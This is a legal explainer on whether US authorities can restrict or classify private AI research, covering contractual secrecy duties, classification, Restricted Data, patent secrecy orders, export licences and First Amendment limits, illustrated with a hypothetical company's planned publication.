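# Can Governments Legally Restrict or Classify Private AI Research?

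## What a government can try to restrict, and by what means

Restrictions on private AI research are legal measures by which a government stops, delays or punishes the spread of AI knowledge that it does not own, whether the researcher is a company, a university or a single person. Most of the laws that US officials could use are ones Congress wrote for other subjects, namely nuclear weapons, patents, military exports and economic sanctions. How far those laws apply to a paper about training neural networks is unsettled in many respects. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had already asked leading AI companies to pause mathematical work that could help break encryption, after that work alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency.

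Whether a particular restriction is lawful depends heavily on what the government wants to hold back and on the legal instrument it picks.

### Four kinds of item

Anyone who learns of a finding or method from a paper, blog post or talk still has to write the software, find the chips and run the training, but the information alone can matter a great deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two researchers at AI safety organisations, describes how physicists in the US chose in 1940, without a government order, to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

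Source code is text in a programming language such as Python. People write, read and debate it, and a computer can also run it once another program has translated it into machine instructions, known as object code. When a company releases code along with a paper, readers don't have to guess at what the paper leaves out.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. People cannot read ideas from weights as they can from a page of text. But the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the parts connect) are enough to run the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training run that someone else has already paid for. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

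A company can give customers access to a running model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers send questions through an application programming interface (API), a channel between their software and the company's. Access is the only one of the four items that a company can withdraw after release. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic shut off its two newest models worldwide within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, also distinguishes the running model from its outputs. If a model writes a working cyberattack, that text is itself information, and a government might try to control it without restricting the rest of the service.

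A rule that covers one of these items can easily miss another. On Rozenshtein's analysis, an export control on weights would apply to a company's own foreign staff but not to its ordinary API customers, because serving those customers doesn't require the weights to leave the company's servers. Mark and Scher also expect US courts to treat the items differently under the Constitution, protecting training algorithms as speech but not weights.

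### Five means of control, and who wields them

The mildest means is a contractual duty of confidentiality, which binds only people who agreed to it. A federal agency can include one in a research grant, a purchase contract or an agreement to test a model, and an employer can include one in a job contract. It often takes the form of prepublication review, which requires the researcher to show a text to the agency or sponsor before publishing it. If the researcher breaks the agreement, the other party can sue or stop paying.

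An official or a statute can designate information as secret without the consent of whoever holds it, and anyone who then discloses it breaks the law. Executive agencies routinely do this with the government's own information. They have much less power over other people's information, and that power comes from a few special statutes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear-weapons information counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, which is why people call it "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the head of the patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding a patent applicant to disclose an invention.

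An export licence is permission to send a controlled item abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department does so for military items and technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the next office, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a specified export by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without going through the usual public rulemaking.

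Only a judge can issue an injunction, which here would be a court order forbidding a named person to publish a particular text. The Justice Department has to request the order and argue for it. Anyone who publishes despite it risks punishment for contempt of court.

The Justice Department can also bring criminal prosecutions after publication, and an agency such as BIS can impose its own fines. The main statutes protecting secrets are the Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher find that prosecutors bring few cases over leaks and fewer still over Restricted Data, partly because a public trial may force the government to reveal more of what it wanted to protect. Agencies often use administrative sanctions instead. Even in cases involving nuclear secrets, prosecutors tend to use the espionage laws. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing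 about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. He was charged with espionage even though some of the documents contained Restricted Data.

These means depend on one another, since secrecy status or a licence rule could not be enforced without a penalty. They differ in who decides and in whether the decision comes before or after the public has seen the text.

### A source of power

A US official who wants to restrict research needs legal authority to do so. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Court ruled against Truman, holding that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself" and that no statute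 authorised the seizure.

To restrict AI research, the government nearly always needs a statute or a contract. A president can also claim power directly from the Constitution, as Truman did, but *Youngstown* shows that such a claim can fail when it is used against a private business. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run a general scheme for approving AI models or classifying AI research. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they had no motive to exaggerate this obstacle.

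An official needs no such power merely to ask. A company may agree to a request, and it may also refuse.

### The First Amendment and the levels of scrutiny

A restriction authorized by statute can still violate the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The amendment generally binds only the government. A company that stops its own employees from publishing does not violate it, as Killion (2024) explains in *Freedom of Speech*, a guide for Congress by one of its staff attorneys. The amendment can apply, however, when the government makes money or a benefit conditional on someone's silence.

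In a free-speech challenge, a court usually asks first whether the law restricts speech at all, then whether that speech is one of the few kinds the First Amendment does not protect, such as fraud or defamation. If the speech is protected, the court asks whether the law targets its content. The answers determine how strong a justification the court requires from the government, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny.

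Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for the government to pass. The government must prove that its restriction serves a compelling interest and does so by the least restrictive means available. Courts normally apply this test to laws that single out speech for its subject or message, and a ban on publishing certain AI training methods looks like such a law. The Supreme Court has counted national security among the compelling interests, so the dispute in a security case is more likely to be about means and evidence. A court might ask whether it would be enough to cut two pages, or to delay publication for three months while someone fixes a vulnerability. Killion adds that the government sometimes loses because it cannot show that the harm is more than conjecture.

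Intermediate scrutiny is milder, requiring that a restriction serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts apply it to content-neutral laws and to laws that regulate conduct but incidentally restrict some speech. Rational-basis review is milder still, and nearly every law passes it because it requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

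The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows that the choice of test can decide whether a law survives. Texas had required pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software, which would have burdened adults less. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. Under that test, Texas did not have to choose the least burdensome option, even if filters might work just as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the decision may widen the use of intermediate scrutiny, though how far is unclear.

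The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a government to qualify for the milder tests by calling speech something else. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it defended the ban as a regulation of professional conduct. Eight of the nine justices disagreed. The counsellor who sued only talked to clients, and the Court held that speech does not become conduct just because a state labels it "treatment". Presumably, labelling a research paper "technology transfer" would not work either. The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants to publish weights, because a government can say it is regulating what the weights do when a computer runs them. Colorado's law also favoured one viewpoint over another, which courts treat as especially suspect, and a limit on AI publication probably would not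 do that.

### Prior restraint

A government can also forbid speech before it happens, rather than punish it afterwards, through an order or licensing rule called a prior restraint. A person prosecuted for a publication can defend it in court when the public can already read it. Under a prior restraint, the public may never learn what was withheld. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, objections to prior restraint go back to the English licensing system, which expired in 1695 and had required state or church approval for every publication.

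US courts therefore apply a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is invalid, and the government must justify the restraint, which it can sometimes do. Killion notes that a court may apply strict scrutiny or may look for procedural safeguards, such as definite standards for the licensing official and a requirement that the government go to court promptly. The Supreme Court has never fully explained how these rules relate to the levels of scrutiny, which leaves judges some discretion.

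An injunction against a publisher is the clearest modern example of a prior restraint. A licensing rule can also be one, though courts worry less about a licence that serves health or safety and is unrelated to speech. Secrecy status is harder to categorize, because the prohibition applies from the start but the penalty comes only after disclosure. Mark and Scher count the classification of private AI research among the "classic" prior restraints, which courts distrust most. They treat a licensing scheme for releasing models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they think courts are more likely to uphold.

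### The running example

An invented case will help to test each rule. A US company that has never taken federal funding wants to publish three things at once:

- a paper on a training method that cuts the computing power needed for a given result tenfold;
- the source code for the method;
- the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, that is, individual arithmetic steps.

Six people wrote the paper. Two of them are foreign nationals who work in the United States on temporary visas.

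Officials would have an obvious reason to object. The method could let a laboratory abroad get the same results with a tenth of the computing, which would make export controls on chips much less effective. The company has no federal funding, which is the most common source of a contractual duty. The visas matter because deemed-export rules apply to foreign staff who are not permanent residents. As a fallback, the company could run the model as a paid service, which would raise the question of access.

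Someone who had to advise this company, or the government, would ask:

1. Has the company promised anyone silence, for instance in an agreement to let an agency test its model?
2. Can an official declare the paper secret, although the government neither paid for the work nor supplied any of it?
3. Does publication count as an export, and did the company already export something when it shared the work with its two foreign authors?
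4. Can the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on this one company by letter, as it seems to have done to Anthropic in June 2026?
5. Could the president step in under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows restrictions on foreign transactions in a declared emergency?
6. Do the paper, the code and the weights each count as speech?
7. Could a judge forbid publication in advance?
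8. How much would that judge take on trust if the government's reasons were themselves secret?
9. What changes if officials only ask the company to wait?
10. Would a new statute on classifying AI research alter any of these answers?
11. What would the company face if it were in the UK, the EU or China?

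## Duties of silence that come with government money, contracts and testing

People can agree to give up part of their freedom to publish. Courts enforce such agreements under a much less demanding test than they apply when the government tries to silence someone who never agreed. A company that wants to publish AI research, or an official who wants to stop it, should therefore check for a signed agreement before looking for a relevant statute.

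### Promises by former intelligence officers

Most of the law here comes from disputes between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its former employees. Victor Marchetti signed a secrecy agreement when he joined in 1955. After resigning, he wrote a novel and a magazine article about intelligence work and planned a book. In 1972 the government asked a court to make him submit his manuscripts for review before publication, and in *United States v. Marchetti* the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, a year earlier, but the newspapers had made no promise of secrecy. The Fourth Circuit allowed the CIA to cut only classified information that officials had not already disclosed, and required it to respond within 30 days.

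Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for review, as he had promised to do. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him for breaking that promise and made him hand over his earnings from the book. In a footnote that later courts have relied on heavily, the justices added that the CIA could have placed "reasonable restrictions" on its employees' speech even without an express agreement.

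Five former intelligence and military employees tried to narrow that rule in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that four agencies' prepublication review systems were so vague and slow that reviewers could censor almost at will. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether the systems were reasonable, found that they were, and dismissed the case. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

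It is unclear how far this applies to an AI company. Marchetti and Snepp held positions of trust and learned secrets from the government. A company that lets an agency test its model has also made a promise, but it learned most of what it knows about the model on its own. The Fourth Circuit has also sometimes refused to enforce a promise of silence. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), a woman had settled a police-misconduct claim and agreed not to talk about it. The city withheld half her settlement after she responded to comments online. The court held that the public's interest in hearing her outweighed the city's interest in enforcing the agreement.

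Courts would very probably enforce a company's promise to keep an agency's classified test results secret. They seem less likely to enforce a promise not to publish the company's own research, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

### Federally funded research

The basic policy for government-funded research is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily keep to themselves.

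NSDD-189 directs agencies to use classification when national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant or contract. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute provides otherwise, so export-control law can still apply. The directive is only a president's instruction to federal agencies. A later president can withdraw it, and a researcher cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

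Contracts often depart from this policy. A standard Pentagon clause, DFARS 252.204-7000 (the number refers to the Defense Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract" or to a related program. There are three ways out:

- the contracting officer approves the release in writing, after a request at least ten business days ahead;
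- the information was already public;
- the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no covered defense information, a category of sensitive but unclassified material.

A contractor must also put a similar clause into its subcontracts. A university laboratory can therefore have a duty of silence to the Pentagon under an agreement with a private company, even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon. The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, so the exact duty depends on the wording of the signed contract.

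Another common source of trouble is "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), a label agencies use for information that is not secret enough to classify but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect. If a contract treats project results as CUI, the researcher may need permission to publish them even though they are unclassified, which is close to what NSDD-189 was meant to prevent. But the CUI regulation excludes information that a private organization holds in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was produced for one, so an official cannot turn a company's independent research into CUI by labeling it.

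Accepting a publication restriction has a further cost, since it can forfeit the fundamental research exclusion from the EAR.

### How far a condition on funding can reach

The government may choose what research to fund, but that does not allow an agency to attach any condition it likes. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had offered Stanford University a contract for research on an artificial heart device. The contract would have required researchers to give notice before publishing preliminary results and would have let the contracting officer block publication, for instance if the findings might harm the agency. Stanford refused to sign, and NIH turned to another institution. A federal trial judge held that the clause was an unconstitutional prior restraint and was too vague for researchers to know what they could say.

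The case helps universities, but it was decided by a single trial court, and other judges need not follow it. It also concerned research on an artificial heart, which raised no question of national security. A judge might well accept a narrower clause that let an agency delay publication for 60 days while it checked a paper for, say, instructions for attacking power grids.

The Supreme Court set a broader limit on funding conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to organizations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement as applied to American groups. It reasoned that a condition can define what the program pays for, but the government cannot use the money to regulate what recipients say outside the program. Chief Justice Roberts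 conceded that this line is hardly clear, since officials can always redefine a program to include the condition. In 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates had no such protection, which could matter to an AI company with a laboratory abroad.

For AI, this suggests that an agency paying for a project on automated hacking could ask to see the papers from that project, but would find it much harder to demand everything else the laboratory writes.

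### Dual-use biology

The US government has used research money as leverage most extensively in biology. Its policies there grew out of a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. A 2014 policy covered universities and companies that received federal money for life-science research and worked with any of 15 dangerous agents or toxins, even if the money for the particular experiment came from elsewhere. An institution that broke the rules could also lose federal funding for its other life-science projects.

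In May 2024 the White House science office issued a replacement policy that covered more pathogens and kept the same basic design. Researchers had to identify risky experiments, and their institution and the funding agency had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could address how the researchers would communicate their results. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

The day before, on May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research (certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious) and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also made funding conditions harsher, so that a violation can make a researcher, and possibly the employer, ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The 120 days ran out in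 early September 2025 without a published replacement, so the funding agency's latest notice is a more reliable guide for grant holders than the 2024 text alone.

These rules mostly govern which experiments people do and only partly limit publication, which probably makes them easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule about papers would be. They also show the limits of using funding as leverage. The 2025 order called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding, and for proposals to Congress where agencies lacked authority over that research. Much of the most advanced AI work has no federal funding because private companies pay for it.

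### Agreements to test AI models

Because the government has little funding to withdraw, it has relied on agreements to test models. The main civilian agency making these agreements is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding, which are often less binding than contracts. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older ones.

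According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

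NIST's announcement does not cover who may publish what. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. The absence of a duty to publish does not imply a duty to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have accepted one.

The recipient of the information can also change after the company signs. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. A company that thought it was sharing information with a standards body may want to know whether its agreement limits who else can receive it.

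### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".

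That access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", among other protections. The order does not specify who is bound by them. Since the same phrase covers intellectual property and insider risk, the main aim may be to stop officials from leaking the company's secrets, but the requirements could equally include promises of secrecy by the company.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The public has not seen the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

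People briefed on the meetings have disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. The framework excludes open models and is not meant to restrict them after release.

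Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response ran to 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained a copy and found nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full. The accompanying index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). Protect Democracy had also requested records identifying the framework's legal authority, but it received none.

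The government's reasons for withholding the seven pages matter to anyone who has read those pages. It relied on three FOIA exemptions, which cover properly classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. Yet *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may be secret. If company staff did receive classified text, they would normally have needed security clearances and had to sign the government's standard nondisclosure agreement. That agreement binds signers for life unless the government releases them, and it assigns to the government any earnings from unauthorized disclosures, much as the Court did in *Snepp*.

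The same problem arises with test results. Officials may share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". Suppose a cleared engineer learns that the company's model passed a secret threshold for breaking into industrial control systems. Under the reasoning in *Marchetti*, the company can still publish its own measurements of the same ability, but the engineer must be careful not to confirm the government's result. It would be simpler to keep the people who receive classified results apart from the people who write the papers.

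Nobody outside the process knows exactly what a participating company has agreed not to disclose. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect a company that also wanted British officials, for example, to test its model.

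### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

Testing is voluntary under the order itself. Section 3(c) rules out reading the testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. President Trump also cited no specific statute for the order, only the Constitution and laws in general, which is enough authority to request testing but would be weak support for requiring it.

Conner argues in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary in name only. His main evidence is the timing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad release in July. The law firm HSF Kramer likewise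 warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the framework.

Section 3(c) of the order limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. Conner therefore reads too much into the text in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. Section 5 also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so section 3(c) gives companies little protection in any case.

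The Anthropic episode is also weak evidence that companies suffer for refusing to take part. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and cooperated before the controls were imposed. Cooperation did not prevent the controls, although it may have helped to get them lifted on June 30. It is uncertain how much the framework was being used in its first weeks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported in August that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

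A company can legally decline, but it has reason to fear what might happen if it does. That fear matters to the constitutional analysis because courts generally enforce a waiver of free-speech rights only if the person gave it knowingly and voluntarily. A company that signed under a specific threat could argue that it never really consented. General nervousness about the administration would probably not be enough. OpenAI told the public in June that it had limited its launch at the government's request, so at that point it evidently did not consider itself bound to hide the request.

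Six companies have since signed the White House accord of September 29, whose text is public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety practices. The accord does not settle what the August framework requires.

### Clauses to look for

A lawyer checking whether a researcher has already promised silence would want to read every grant, contract, subcontract and testing agreement for the following:

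- What counts as confidential. A clause limited to information the government supplies is far less restrictive than one that includes the company's own results.
- Whether the agency may only comment on a draft or can also veto it, and what happens if it misses its deadline.
- Words such as "pertaining to" or "related program", which can pull in work that the government did not pay for.
- Any treatment of results as CUI, and whether the contracting officer has declared the project fundamental research in writing.
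- Limits on foreign staff, or on sharing a model with foreign governments.
- A ban on revealing that the agreement, or a request to delay publication, exists.
- Which other agencies may receive what the company hands over.
- How long the duty lasts, and whether the government can seek an injunction or the company's earnings.

A search for these duties should include the authors' own obligations, because someone who once held a clearance, or who works part-time at a university on a Pentagon contract, may owe a duty of silence that their employer doesn't know about.

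The company in the running example has taken no federal money, so it has no contractual duty to the government to keep the paper, the code or the weights secret, unless it or one of the six authors has signed some other agreement. The August framework, as Axios describes it, would not cover a model with open weights. If the company instead offered the model as a paid service, officials might invite it to submit the model for testing, and it should read the terms on publication before agreeing.

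## Whether officials can declare private research secret

An official might still try to make a paper secret even if nobody connected with it has agreed to keep it confidential. In the US, the possible legal grounds are a presidential order on classification, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act. The order applies only to information the government has a claim to. The two statutes do not require such a claim, but the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who apply for a patent.

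### Ordinary classification

Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still appears to be in force, since *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, cited it as authority in July 2026.

To classify something for the first time, an official with the necessary authority must establish that:

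- the US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or has it under its "control";
- it falls into one of eight listed categories;
- its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can identify or describe.

The categories of classifiable information would cover much AI research, since they include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters "relating to the national security". The main protection for private research is therefore the requirement that the government own, produce or control the information.

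The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This may not protect an AI paper, because an official who wants to suppress it will presumably think the connection is clear. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and they are supposed to leave it unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. But none of these limits gives a private party a right to sue. Someone who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its status within the agency and then before a panel of officials, whose decisions the president can change.

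The order's sanctions, such as reprimands and loss of access, apply only to federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. To punish anyone else, prosecutors need a criminal statute. The most obvious one is the Espionage Act, which protects information "relating to the national defense". Courts have generally read that phrase to mean information the government closely holds, which makes it hard to apply to a training method that a company invented and kept on its own servers.

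A president could sign a new order that dropped the ownership requirement. The order would bind federal officials, but *Youngstown* suggests that it could not require a private company to keep its research secret without authority from a statute or the Constitution.

### Sharing a finding with an agency

"Control" is the vaguest part of the test, and its meaning has become a practical question now that officials invite AI developers to submit unreleased models for evaluation. If a company discovers that its model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids and sends an agency a report, it is unclear whether the government then controls the finding.

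Executive Order 13526 does not define "control". Its 1995 predecessor, signed by President Clinton, defined it as the authority of the agency "that originates information", or its successor, to regulate access to that information. Under that definition, the government would not control a report that originated with a company. Without the definition, officials have some room to argue that possessing a copy of the report amounts to control.

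A narrower reading seems better supported, under which control over material in private hands comes from a legal right to direct what happens to it. The current order's definition of "records" includes those held by a contractor or grantee if the agency controls them "under the terms of the contract", license, certificate or grant. A testing agreement could create such a right if it let the agency decide who may see the company's results, but probably not if it only let officials examine the model.

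On any reading of the order, officials can classify what they write themselves, such as an assessment of how the reported flaws would affect a particular military base. That assessment may repeat the company's finding. The order allows for the same facts existing elsewhere, since information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses "identical or similar information" without authorization. No court appears to have held that giving the government a copy makes the company's original secret. A company would still be wise to keep dated records of what it knew before the meeting, so it can later prove it did not learn the finding from officials.

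### Restricted Data

Congress took a different approach to nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of the following subjects, except data that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
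- the use of that material to produce energy.

The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons and reactors secret by default, regardless of who owns it and without any finding that disclosure would cause harm. Officials have released much of this information over the decades, including most of what engineers need to build ordinary power reactors.

The penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. Under a lesser offense, current and former government employees, contractors and licensees can be fined for knowingly disclosing the data to an unauthorized person. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure, as the government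 did in 1979 when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

The Energy Department has a special procedure for classifying data that private people generate without a government contract. *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make the decision personally and in writing, and the department to publish a notice. The 2025 Code of Federal Regulations kept these requirements and adds that the notice need not reveal any details. The department changed some part of these regulations around the start of July 2026, so the current wording of the procedure may differ.

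This procedure fits poorly with the idea that nuclear information is born secret, because data that were secret from the start should not need the Secretary's signature. The procedure's practical effect is probably to put the researcher on notice. A physicist who posts a calculation in good faith might plausibly deny having any reason to expect harm, but that would be much harder after a letter from the Secretary of Energy.

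### The SILEX decision

The best-known use of this power concerned SILEX, short for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation". Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. SILEX uses lasers tuned to affect molecules containing that isotope, which makes them easier to separate from the rest. Australian scientists developed the technique in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*.

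In June 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified "certain privately generated information" about SILEX, a laser enrichment technique. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), in the newsletter Secrecy News, reported that the government had not used this power in more than twenty years and called the decision "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech". In a later correction, Secrecy News quoted the department's classification director, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, as recalling at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment.

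The department's policy partly explains the nine years between invention and classification. It let researchers work openly on new separation methods until the work showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. So even in the field where "born secret" is the rule, some information becomes secret only once it looks useful.

SILEX is weak evidence that the government could silence an unwilling company. By 2001 its developers were working with a US enrichment company under an agreement between the American and Australian governments. The developers had good commercial reasons to cooperate, and nobody seems to have challenged the decision in court.

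### Nuclear results from an AI model

Restricted Data is defined by subject, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model produced the result. If a company's model worked out a new warhead component, the design would be Restricted Data even if no employee had a security clearance or had ever spoken to the Energy Department. A model is perhaps more likely to find a cheaper way to enrich uranium, since a commercial laboratory could have a peaceful reason to look for one. Judging by SILEX, officials would step in when the method began to look practical.

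General research tools are much harder to bring within the definition. An algorithm that makes physics simulations run twice as fast would help both weapons designers and weather forecasters. If helping weapons designers were enough to make it "data concerning" atomic weapons, a large part of applied mathematics would be secret. A paper that tuned the same algorithm to simulate an imploding plutonium core would fit the definition more easily.

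The law is less clear about a model that can produce Restricted Data when someone asks the right questions. Officials could argue that the weights contain the data in a form that people can't read. The developer could answer that the weights are a general tool and that the law applies only to particular outputs. No court appears to have decided the question.

The developer may also struggle to find out whether an output is secret. Under the Energy Department's long-standing "no comment" policy, people with authorized access may not confirm that classified information circulating in public is classified or accurate. A company with no cleared staff could therefore find an alarming answer in its test logs and have no easy way to judge it. Reporting the answer privately to the department would be safer than publishing it as an example of what the model can do.

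### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, but officials can use it only when someone applies for a patent. A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes that explanation.

Patent office staff screen new applications, including provisional ones, against a list of sensitive technologies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on private inventors, notes that the current list is classified. The last version to become public with its details intact dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators, so an inventor can't easily predict what the staff will flag.

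If an application matches the list, the office shows it to the relevant defense agency. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (USPTO, 2025). The mildest kind of order covers export-controlled technology and allows the applicant to file in certain friendly countries, such as the UK. Stricter orders cover classified information and anything that does not fit the other kinds.

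While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor and anyone else who knows of it may not disclose the invention without permission, and the patent office will not grant the patent. A willful violation can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office can also treat the invention as abandoned after a violation, in which case the inventor loses the right to patent it.

An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it any number of times if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders need no annual renewal during a war or certain national emergencies. President Truman declared such an emergency in 1950, and it kept orders in force without yearly review until 1979. The inventor can petition for release and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, since the inventor may not know why officials chose the application.

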